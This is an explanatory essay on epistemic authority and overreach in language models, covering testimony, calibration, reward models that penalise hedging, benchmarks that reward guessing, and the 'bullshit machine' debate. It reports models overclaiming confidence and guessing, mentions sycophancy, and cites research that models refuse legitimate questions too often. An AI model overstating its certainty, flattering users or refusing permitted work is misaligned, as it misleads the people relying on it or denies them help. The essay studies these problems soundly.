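# Epistemic misalignment and authority overreach when people work with language models

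## What is epistemic authority, and how can a language model overstep it?

A source has epistemic authority for a person when it is substantially better placed than that person to answer a given kind of question correctly. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and the idea comes from social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for what they know. A doctor has this authority for most patients, and a resident has it for a tourist looking for the station. People now ask the same sorts of question of large language models, the programs that generate fluent replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Those replies can sound more reliable than the model is, and users, for reasons of their own, can also give them more weight than they deserve. "Authority overreach" refers to both problems.

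### Learning from others

Most of what anyone knows came from somebody else. People learn their date of birth from others, for example, and few have measured the distance to the Sun themselves. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, which includes anything one person tells another, not just statements in court. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers regard it as perhaps the only way people could have as broad a knowledge as they think they do. He quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful".

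Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe what a speaker says. Some hold that the hearer needs evidence from past experience that speakers of this kind tend to be right. Others hold that the hearer may believe by default and needs a reason only to doubt. The subject matter also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who mentions that the taco truck is open. The friend's word is plainly enough to justify believing that, but it is much less clear that it is enough to justify believing that eating carne asada is wrong or that the mural on the truck is beautiful.

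The philosopher Michael Welbourne, quoted in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), holds that anyone who ventures to tell another person something "assumes the mantle of authority". According to one disputed family of theories, the speaker also offers an assurance, as if adding "take my word for it", and the hearer may then leave the speaker to justify the claim. It is doubtful that a program can offer an assurance, but a language model's answers still have the grammatical form of telling someone something.

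### Authority and expertise

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition of epistemic authority from Jäger's work. A source is an epistemic authority for a person in a given domain, at a given time and relative to a goal such as gaining true beliefs, if two conditions hold. The person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and the source has this ability because it is in a substantially better epistemic position than the person in that domain at that time.

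The qualification "substantially" rules out a source that is right 80% of the time when S is right 78% of the time, which is Jäger's example. The reference to a time allows authority to lapse. If a sensible doctor one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. "Able and prepared to help" excludes a brilliant specialist whom laypeople cannot understand.

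Expertise, unlike epistemic authority, doesn't depend on who is asking. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger quotes, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and the number of true beliefs must also be very large in absolute terms. But a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being much of an ichthyologist, and most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children. A high score on a medical exam is therefore evidence of something like expertise, but it doesn't settle whether a model is an authority for the person using it, who may be a worried parent or a cardiologist.

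The definition is awkward for studying misplaced trust because it requires S to believe *truly* that A is better placed. If a user is mistaken about this, A does not count as an authority for them. Jäger separately describes a *de facto* authority, which is better placed whatever S believes. From here on, "epistemic authority" means *de facto* authority.

### Knowing and sounding as if one knows

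Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk turn by turn, distinguish what a speaker is in a position to know from how certain the speaker sounds. *Epistemic status* is a person's standing relative to the others in the conversation, including what they have the access or the right to know. In *Epistemic Status*, Heritage (2026) writes of "territories of knowledge", some of which belong to a single person, such as memories or the habits of a pet, and some to a profession. *Epistemic stance* is the knowledge a speaker claims to have, for instance by asserting something instead of asking it.

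An emergency call in Heritage's *Epistemic Stance* (2026) shows how carefully speakers match their claims to what they know. The operator asks the caller, a bystander at a road accident, whether anyone is hurt. The caller first says flatly that the people involved are not injured, then only that they don't look injured, and then that they say they're fine. Within a few seconds, the caller has narrowed the claim to what they could see and hear.

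Speakers generally keep their stance in line with their status, and others hold them to account when they don't, which makes tone informative. Hearers also tend to know roughly what the speaker is in a position to know, and according to Heritage this matters more than the wording. For example, "You know where he is then" has the form of a statement, but hearers take it as a question if both parties know that only the hearer has the information. Users of a language model rarely know how reliable it is on the question at hand, so they have little sense of its status to check its stance against.

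What remains is the stance, and people are responsive to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) connects this with the Maxim of Quality, the conversational norm of saying only what one believes or has enough evidence for. A hearer who counts on the norm will read confidence as a sign of evidence. The paper points to research on witnesses in which people leaned on expressed confidence even where the account contained contradictions and fallacies. It suggests, as a possibility only, that a model's output is compelling for the same reason. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, who bring the ideas of status and stance to language models, note that models can sound authoritative while their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that users often treat them as authorities anyway. (They use "epistemic authority"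 for a model's *claim* to knowledge or to the right to advise, which is nearer to stance than to status.)

### Why training does not tie tone to truth

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the program learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second program (the *reward model*) learns to predict which answers people would prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that score well. Developers now also use other kinds of training, such as rewarding the model for solving problems with checkable solutions.

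A language model can predict text well and still make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They relate writing to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this sorting by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The proof shows that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort true ones from false ones if its training text didn't include them. A method from Alan Turing estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear in it exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there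 only once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The wrong dates will look just like the right ones, because people write birthdays as plain dates.

A base model often has usable information about its own reliability. The probabilities it assigns to its answers are often well *calibrated*, meaning that they closely match the share of answers that turn out to be right. But these probabilities are internal, and nothing in pretraining makes the model's wording reflect them.

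Post-training could repair this, and it does remove some errors, including common misconceptions, but it rewards answers that people or graders like. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, whereas a sensible scorer would score them lower. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. These were public reward models of modest size, and the large companies may well have better ones, but one of the five led a standard leaderboard at the time.

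Grading also encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than an admission of ignorance. Similarly, a student who doesn't know a date in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does better to write "September 30" than to leave a blank.

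*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while the gap between the models' probabilities and their actual accuracy widened by 13.1 points. The increase in that gap ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to about 32 for the smaller Gemma. Post-training therefore does not have to severely damage calibration, but nothing built into it protects calibration either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to the fact that training improves what developers measure, and they generally do not measure calibration.

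### Warranted, claimed and granted authority

*Warranted authority* is the weight a model's answer deserves, given how reliable the model and the user each are on that kind of question. *Claimed authority* is how reliable the answer's wording and manner make it seem to an ordinary reader. *Granted authority* is the weight the user actually gives the answer. Authority overreach occurs when claimed or granted authority exceeds warranted authority.

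Suppose someone asks a model whether a new painkiller is safe with the blood thinner they already take. The model answers in words that an ordinary reader would take to mean 95% certainty, but it is right on only 75% of questions of this type. The user knows no pharmacology, so they should also be 75% confident in the answer, but they act as if they were 99% confident. The model overclaims by 20 points (95 − 75) and the user over-grants by 24 (99 − 75). Over a hundred such questions, the wording would lead a reader to expect five wrong answers and this user acts as if there will be one, but there are 25. Believing the wording accounts for at most 20 of the user's 24 points, so the other four must come from something else, perhaps a run of good answers on easier subjects.

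Here, "acting as if" refers to whether the user calls a pharmacist. Assuming a call would catch any error, it is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the trouble of calling. At 99% reliability, the harm must be more than 100 times the trouble, while at 75% it need only be more than four times. A user who treats a 75% reliable answer as 99% reliable therefore skips a call they ought to make when the harm is between four and 100 times the trouble. If the harm is greater than that, they call anyway and the over-granting does no damage.

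The authority a model warrants depends on who is using it. If a pharmacist gets 90% of these questions right unaided, the questions are yes-or-no, and the pharmacist and the model make mistakes independently, then the pharmacist is right three times in four when the two disagree. The model is no authority for this person, but a disagreement with it should still lower the pharmacist's confidence from 90% to 75%. *Deference* goes further than giving a source some weight. It means believing or acting on something because a source says so, and not on one's own assessment of the reasons. Philosophers dispute whether an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons, which they call *preemption*.

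Giving a model's answer too little weight is also an error. Suppose a user's hunches about drug interactions are right 55% of the time and the model's answers are right 75% of the time. If the user reads the model's answers but follows the hunches, they will make about 45 mistakes in a hundred questions, instead of about 25. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call this underreliance. It can come from an inflated view of one's own abilities or from distrust after a machine's past errors, and some researchers speak of "algorithm aversion". A model's wording can also understate its reliability. If this model's answer conveys only 50% certainty, it underclaims by 25 points.

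In practice, the authority a model claims does not always match the authority people grant it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people often relied on strongly confident wording, but not always (about 65% of the time). People seem to grant too much authority more often than too little. In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

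### Neighbouring terms

"Authority overreach" has no settled definition in the research literature, and the definition above is this report's own. Several better-known terms cover parts of the same idea.

Of the related terms, *epistemic overreach* sounds most like authority overreach. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, use it for explanations that imply more than the available evidence can justify. They had models explain unusual days in college students' records of sleep, activity and mood. If a record showed a bad night, the model might add that the student was under stress, which the data could not establish. An explanation can overreach in this sense without being obviously false, and the student may indeed have been stressed. Epistemic overreach depends on the evidence supplied with the question, while authority overreach depends on how often the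 model is right on questions of that kind.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *epistemic miscalibration* for cases where the assertiveness of a model's wording doesn't reflect its internal certainty. Overclaiming is close to this but is judged by a different standard, since wording that matches a model's internal certainty still overclaims if that certainty is too high. *Overconfidence* is the most common term, but it is used more loosely. It often refers to a model's internal probabilities, as in the multiple-choice comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, and a model can be overconfident in that sense while its prose is modest.

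Other terms concern the user. Jäger's *False Authorities* (2024) defines a false authority as one that people wrongly believe can help them reach their epistemic goals. An authority is either false or not, whereas over-granting comes in degrees and can happen with a genuine authority. The model in the drug example is substantially better placed than a user who knows no pharmacology, but the user still grants it 24 points too many.

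*Overreliance* is accepting a model's answer when it would have been better not to. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour rather than an attitude, which separates it from trust. A person can trust a model and still check its answer, or distrust it and copy the answer in haste. Overreliance also differs from over-granting. A user who treats the drug answer as 99% reliable, when only 75 in a hundred such answers are correct, gives it too much weight every time, but comes to no harm when it is correct and overrelies only in the other 25 cases.

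## What do researchers mean by "epistemic misalignment"?

Broadly, epistemic misalignment is a mismatch between what a model's output is worth as a source of knowledge and how the model presents it or people treat it. Suppose a model tells someone that a new painkiller is "probably safe" with their blood thinner. The person may treat this as established when it isn't. They may take "probably" as a report of the model's confidence. They may have wanted a source or a blunter reply, but had no good way to ask for one. Or the answer may have replaced thinking they would otherwise have done. Researchers have used "epistemic misalignment", or a close variant, for each of these problems. The problems can occur separately, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

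### Output treated as knowledge

In *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, Woodruff and Hewitt (2026) use "epistemic misalignment" to mean the habit of treating a model's fluent output as authoritative knowledge. They argue that the output isn't knowledge because it lacks reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described inquiry as a struggle that begins in doubt and ends in belief. The doubt has to be real, as when something surprises us, and the belief is a habit we are prepared to act on. For example, someone who has worked out that two drugs are safe together will keep acting on that belief until they meet a reason to doubt it. On this view, whether a sentence is knowledge depends partly on how someone came to believe it, so being well put or even true isn't enough.

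Wilfrid Sellars argued that calling a state "knowledge" places it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can ask others to do the same. A parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees red things may be very reliable, but it can't justify what it says, and people don't expect it to.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides cognition into three levels. The autonomous mind does fast, automatic work such as recognising a face. The algorithmic mind does effortful computation, roughly what intelligence tests measure. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and beliefs and determines when a quick answer needs a second look. Woodruff and Hewitt say that models are strong at the autonomous and algorithmic levels, including at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but that reflective control "remains a distinctly human function".

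The argument is roughly that knowledge is something an inquirer arrives at and then answers for, and that both require reflective control, which language models don't have. On this view, their output isn't knowledge, and people who regard it as knowledge are mistaken about its standing. The three conditions that models fail to meet correspond fairly naturally to the three thinkers: reflective regulation to Stanovich, normative commitment to Sellars, and resistance to revision to Peirce's settled belief. "Resistance to revision" is an odd phrase, since most people count willingness to revise as a virtue. It makes most sense as a demand that a knower not drop a claim without a reason. Woodruff and Hewitt also propose an AI partner that supports inquiry without claiming authority, and a scheme for measuring people's epistemic agency.

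A model's output can be reliable even if all of this is right. A thermometer has no commitments, but it is usually right about the temperature. If 75% of a model's answers about drug interactions are correct, they are correct whether or not the model is committed to them. A lack of commitment shows at most that the knowledge isn't the *model's*. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) gives the examples of a telescope, which doesn't perceive as an observer does, and a database, which has no memories of its own past. Both are indispensable to knowledge when people control what goes in, check what comes out and take responsibility for how they use it.

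Commitment does give people some reason to trust each other, though. A pharmacist who will have to answer for bad advice has a reason to look things up, and a customer can count on this without knowing the pharmacist's record. A customer who asks a model can't rely on this and needs a track record instead. Concern for its reputation may put some of the same pressure on the developer, but that reputation depends on how the model does overall and hardly at all on any one answer.

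The other two conditions affect reliability more directly. Suppose a model gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right but switches 40% of its answers, right and wrong alike, when the user asks "Are you sure?" In a hundred questions, it keeps 45 of its 75 right answers and corrects 10 of its 25 wrong ones, so asking it to double-check lowers its accuracy from 75% to 55%. Weak reflective regulation is also a problem if it means that the model can't warn the user about its likely errors.

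### Hedges read as degrees of belief

*Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems* (Kejriwal, 2026) sorts uncertainty into four quadrants by whether it belongs to a human or a machine and whether it stays internal or is communicated.

| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Bayesian credence: a degree of belief, such as being 70% sure | Linguistic hedges, such as "probably" |
| **Model** | Frequentist risk: the average error over many cases, which training minimises | Preference-optimised language: wording that training has fitted to what raters prefer |

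When a person says "probably", listeners take it as a sign of how confident that person is. Kejriwal argues that people read a model's "probably" the same way, although the wording comes from reinforcement learning on human preferences and has a statistical penalty behind it. Kejriwal concludes that people and models represent and communicate uncertainty in "fundamentally incompatible ways", because people assign it through a grounded, causal understanding of the world and models do so by minimising risk over their training data.

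For the internal quadrants, "incompatible" seems too strong. In pretraining, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If a certain continuation occurs with frequency *q* and the model gives it probability *p*, the average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.7, for example, a *p* of 0.7 costs about 0.61 on average and a *p* of 0.99 costs about 1.39. Minimising this risk therefore pushes the model towards the same number that a well-informed person would have as a credence, at least where the question is what text comes next. The number has a different origin in the two cases, but a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is equally useful whatever produced it, provided that it rains on 70% of such days. Wording is another matter, since raters' approval isn't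 a penalty of this kind.

Evidence for Kejriwal's claim would have to show that the words don't match accuracy and that people still read them as degrees of belief. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested the first part in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They had up to ten annotators in each of seven languages read hedged answers and mark the lowest and highest probability that each conveyed. They then used these readings to score the hedges of 23 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by consistency across repeated answers, worded hedges, and stated percentages. Hedging also seemed to make the internal probabilities less reliable. Their average gap from accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 when the models simply answered and 0.28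 when they had to answer with a hedge.

So models do lose information when they turn probabilities into words, much as the taxonomy suggests. Two other results fit it less well. When the models had to answer without a list of options, worded hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, with a gap of 0.49 compared with 0.54, though both figures are poor. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the internal probabilities worse calibrated but the verbal expressions better calibrated. This improvement would be surprising if post-training only fitted hedges to raters' tastes. Terranova and colleagues attribute it to the models' following instructions and producing the requested format, so it may be weak evidence about self-knowledge.

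People's interpretations of hedges vary more than the table shows, so a hedge doesn't convey a single credence. English-speaking annotators gave hedges a range about 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident expressions as conveying more confidence than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read the most confident ones as conveying less.

The experiment also doesn't test the second part of Kejriwal's claim. Annotators had to judge how likely the AI appeared to *consider* its answer correct, which already invites them to read the hedge as a degree of belief. A better test would be to tell only some readers that a model's hedges come from training on raters' preferences, and see whether those readers rely on the hedges less than the others do.

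Factors other than uncertainty can also affect what a model says about risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. So someone worried about a drug interaction might hear less about the odds than someone who asks out of curiosity. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson to Kejriwal's about how people and models differ. It argues for reducing the difference by having models imitate, to some degree, how humans express uncertainty.

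### What users want and what they can ask for

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, are concerned with how users want knowledge delivered. (The phrase has an older use, too. In *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), epistemic alignment is partly a matter of how well the people whom a government's AI system affects know what it does.) They define a user's *epistemic profile* with three parts:

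- a number between 0 and 1 for how the user trades error against ignorance, where 0 means avoiding false statements at the cost of leaving things out and 1 means covering as much as possible
- an ordering of the possible responses by how much the user prefers them
- a checklist of aids for judging an answer, such as citations, each of which the user either wants or doesn't

The system has a profile of the same form. An epistemic alignment problem exists when the distance between the two profiles, *d*(*E*ᵤ, *E*ₛ), exceeds an acceptable threshold *θ*. This definition is more an illustration than a measurement, because someone would still have to decide how to combine a difference between two numbers with a difference between two orderings.

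Clark and colleagues derive ten challenges from the philosophical literature. A system should work for people with little skill in prompting, abstain from answering when it should, cover a suitable range of viewpoints and hedge appropriately. It should handle questions whose answers depend on cultural or other context, resolve ambiguity, use what it knows about the user and avoid *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). It should refer people to a better tool when there is one and give accurate citations.

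The evidence that users care about these things comes from 128 custom instructions that people had posted on Reddit. Custom instructions are standing requests that a chatbot applies to every conversation. About 92% addressed at least one of the ten challenges, and 80% addressed several. People who post their custom instructions aren't typical users, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the demand is. Clark and colleagues also reviewed documents and product features from OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2025, OpenAI's published specification mentioned all ten challenges, but neither company's interface had dedicated controls for citation standards or expressions of uncertainty, or any way to confirm that the model had followed a preference.

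A model can be perfectly aligned in this sense and still overreach. One user in the collection told the chatbot to "skip disclaimers about your expertise level", and another told it to "act as the most qualified expert in the given subject". A model that complies matches the user's profile better and claims more authority, without obviously becoming more accurate. The checklist has the same weakness, since Clark and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's trust even when the citations were random. Clark and colleagues say that satisfying preferences shouldn't override everything else, and warn that it could lead to sycophancy. But their definition measures only the distance between what the user wants and what the system delivers, not the share of answers that are right.

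### Seven fault lines and "Epistemia"

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) look for the mismatch in how humans and models produce answers. They divide human judgment into seven stages, compare each with a corresponding stage of a model's operation, and call the differences fault lines.

| Fault line | Human judgment | A language model, on their account |
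|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social experience | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Picks out objects, people and intentions | Cuts text into tokens, which are short strings of characters |
| Experience | Draws on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draws on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Follows emotions, goals and values | Has no aims of its own |
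| Causality | Uses causal models and asks what would have happened otherwise | Relies on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Monitors uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Has no such monitor and must always produce an answer |
| Value | Reflects identity, morality and real stakes | Predicts likely text, with nothing at stake |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result *Epistemia*, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Users feel that they know something without having evaluated it. The researchers distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, and from mistaking a system for an expert. They argue that both of those presuppose a source that could in principle deserve trust. Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and calibrated.

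If so, evidence for or against it could not come from benchmark scores. It would have to come from users, and in particular from whether they stop checking and weighing claims once they are given a ready-made answer. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Epistemia as an "architectural phenomenon", because the same model can serve one person who checks every answer and another who checks none, and only the second seems to have the condition. It is also unclear why Epistemia should be specific to machines, since a patient who takes a doctor's word skips the work of judging too. Presumably the reply is that the doctor has done that work, whereas with a model nobody has, but this depends on whether the paper's fault lines hold up.

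Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. It compares a human being who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without its retrieval tools, its interface, its users or the organisations that decide what to do with its output. Much of the difference between them therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. People also reason from correlations and express badly calibrated confidence, and science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch their mistakes. Cabitza and Colombo want researchers to evaluate the whole practice in which people produce, check and use an answer.

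They also appeal to Peirce, but draw a different lesson from him than Woodruff and Hewitt do. In an 1868 essay, Peirce denied that people have direct access to an inner world of thought. He held that we infer what goes on in our minds from outward facts, and that all thinking takes place in signs. If he was right, the difference between people and models can't simply be that people have a self-contained inner judge.

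Some of the fault lines also rest on old evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper for the claim that models operate on statistical regularities and not on representations of the world, and a 2020 book for the claim that models don't track truth or causal structure. Both came out before ChatGPT. The researchers describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of words, with nothing to separate true continuations from false ones. This description fits pretraining better than it fits newer methods that reward a model for reaching solutions a program can check. Those rewards depend on truth, though only in subjects where solutions can be checked. The claims about motivation and value are less dated because they concern what sort of thing a model is more than what it can do.

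Quattrociocchi and colleagues' boldest claim is that models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they have no ability to monitor and regulate their own thinking. A model must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". Clark and colleagues cite research in which models decline legitimate questions too often. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also recommend testing when a system refuses to answer, which would make little sense if it couldn't refuse. Their better argument is that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect any internal signal of confidence.

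That claim is testable, and the results are mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that models are generally weak to moderate at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Leading models can predict their own success better than chance, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with a task. Most models also fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words. One study in the survey found that GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model, could report how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can. The earlier GPT-4o lacked this ability. "Entirely" is therefore wrong, but there is good evidence that models monitor themselves unevenly and report the results badly.

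### Could any result show that a model's output is knowledge?

Woodruff and Hewitt write that reflective control "remains" human, which seems to allow that this could change. Whether an experiment could prove them wrong depends on how one reads their three conditions.

Reflective regulation is the easiest to test. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training had left out. (The comparison flatters the training somewhat, since the later predictions came from a readout attached to the model's internal activity and the earlier ones from its words.)

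What the models had learned varied with the subject. In arithmetic, where the new topics resembled the old ones, one model's predictions followed its accuracy almost perfectly (0.99). On unfamiliar medical topics, the same kind of model's predictions followed its consistency, or how strongly it favoured one option, more closely than its accuracy (0.94 against 0.81). It was therefore confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. A monitor like this can detect hesitation, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. People miss many of their own consistent mistakes too, so it would be unfair to demand perfection. But a model that regularly caught such mistakes in unfamiliar subjects would be good evidence against the claim that reflective control is distinctly human.

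Researchers can also test a model's resistance to revision by challenging its answers, sometimes with good evidence and sometimes just by insisting they are wrong, and checking whether the model changes them only when given good evidence.

Normative commitment is harder. Rousse, who writes on self-consciousness and AI, divides "epistemic answerability" into forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts among them and revising them. Researchers could look for each in a model's behaviour. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that a single capacity, meta-reflection, is necessary and sufficient for normative commitment. If this is right, engineers could in principle build a system that has commitments, and Woodruff and Hewitt's claim would be false of that system.

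Others will find this too quick. Rousse ties answerability to a subject with a unified standpoint, and one might add that nobody is committed to a claim unless others can blame them for it. On this view, a model that passed every behavioural test would still only be acting as if it were committed. Millière (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition, and more testing is unlikely to settle those. If commitment requires such a subject, no test of a model's behaviour can refute Woodruff and Hewitt's claim. But the claim then has no bearing on how much weight the painkiller answer deserves, because a patient would have good reason to believe a model that was always right, even if on this view it did not produce knowledge.

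## Can a language model be an epistemic authority at all?

Many philosophers would deny that a language model can be an authority, however often it is right. They usually argue that an authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice does, that knowledge and understanding require beliefs, and that language models have no beliefs.

Rico Hauswald examined this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Its conclusion is awkward because users relate to models much as novices relate to human authorities. Someone who asks a model about two drugs, like someone who asks a pharmacist, may get an answer they couldn't have worked out and can't easily check. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that Hauswald sees three possible responses: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have mental states such as beliefs,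 or revise the concept of authority to include models. Hauswald revises the concept, while Mizrahi denies that models are authorities.

### Does an authority need beliefs?

Few philosophers in this debate attribute beliefs to language models. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, says that nobody can be certain models lack mental states, but that it is reasonable to presume so for now. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, takes a firmer view and argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world. A language model trained on transcripts of chess games and chatter about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving.

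Magnus discusses some evidence on the other side. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on recorded games of Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello moves. He says any such representation in a chatbot would be part of a model of everything people write, including commentary on Shakespeare's play, and the rest of that model could distort it. But this shows only that a chatbot's representation of the board would be unreliable, and people's beliefs can be unreliable too.

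Having beliefs wouldn't be enough to make a language model an authority. Its beliefs would also have to be mostly true, and its answers would have to express them, which training on people's preferences doesn't guarantee. If both conditions held, its answers would be reliable, and it would no longer be obvious why the person asking should care whether the model has beliefs.

Hauswald's revised account therefore leaves them out. In the version that Mizrahi quotes, a user defers to a model by taking its outputs as indicators that certain propositions are true, strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude that the output suggests. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth. The account is functional because it defines an authority by what it does for the user and ignores what goes on inside it.

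Bell objects that this lets in too much. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the tree would be an authority on its own age, and authority would amount to "mere reliability". A defender could reply that a tree doesn't answer questions. A person has to know that each ring stands for a year, count the rings and draw the conclusion, whereas a model states the conclusion itself and can answer further questions on the same subject. Requiring a source to answer questions across a subject would exclude trees without again requiring an authority to have beliefs. It might still let in a good database of drug interactions, but that seems tolerable, since people already call reference works authoritative.

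### Does it matter that models are indifferent to truth?

Mizrahi first argues that if language models are "bullshit machines", they don't deserve the respect that people owe to epistemic authorities. "Bullshit" here is a technical term from a 1986 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the college newspaper The Bachelor, quotes a definition in which someone bullshits when truth is crucial to what they are doing but they take "no interest" in whether what they say is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it.

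Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's definition of bullshit to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). In a passage quoted by VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know it all know nothing*, they wrote that the models produce text meant to look "truth-apt", or capable of being true or false, "without any actual concern for truth". Magnus also uses Frankfurt's definition and concludes that a chatbot "is just not the sort of thing which could be an authority".

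The charge doesn't depend on the output being false. The Bachelor accepts that most of it may be true and calls all of it bullshit anyway. This weakens the charge as an argument against authority, since it would apply equally to a model that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time. Hauswald made the point in the title of a reply that the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published in early 2026: *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

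People who are indifferent to truth are usually unreliable, because people usually find things out only if they care to. An estate agent who will say anything to sell a house, for example, probably hasn't looked at the roof. A thermometer is accurate because of how somebody built it. If a model's answers are reliable, it must likewise be because of its training and tools. The Bachelor acknowledges that the developers' concern for truth is relevant, since an unreliable model would be worth little to them. But that concern affects the answers only through what training rewards, and training often rewards confident guessing.

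Others object that calling models bullshitters makes them seem too human. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* recommends treating them as formal systems, like the sets of rules linguists use to generate sentences, rather than as "failed communicators". On this view, models aren't bullshitting, because only something that can aim at truth can be faulted for neglecting it. But this doesn't help show that they are epistemic authorities.

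The charge has more force as a description of behaviour. A careful person who reaches the edge of what they know will slow down or stop, while a bullshitter carries on in the same tone. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes 2025) mentions research in which newer models were more willing to answer questions that they then got wrong. Magnus explains the effect on readers using a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a field, and *contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. The two tend to go together in people, since it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without picking up some physics. Readers can therefore take a person's expert style as some evidence of expertise. Language models learn the style directly, so their style is much weaker evidence.

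Magnus also doubts that anyone can give a useful figure for a chatbot's reliability. The figure would vary with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers change their systems between conversations. This is a serious practical difficulty for users trying to recognise an authority, but it does not show that a chatbot cannot be one, just as a surgeon may be excellent even if nobody has recorded their success rate.

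Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes defining bullshit by the quality of a model's output instead of the model's attitude to truth. A model's legal citations could then count as bullshit even if its arithmetic did not, and developers could work on fixing the problem. The definition would no longer fit Frankfurt's idea very well, since a sincere but muddled essay might count as bullshit and a con artist's accurate patter might not, but this matters little to someone deciding what to believe.

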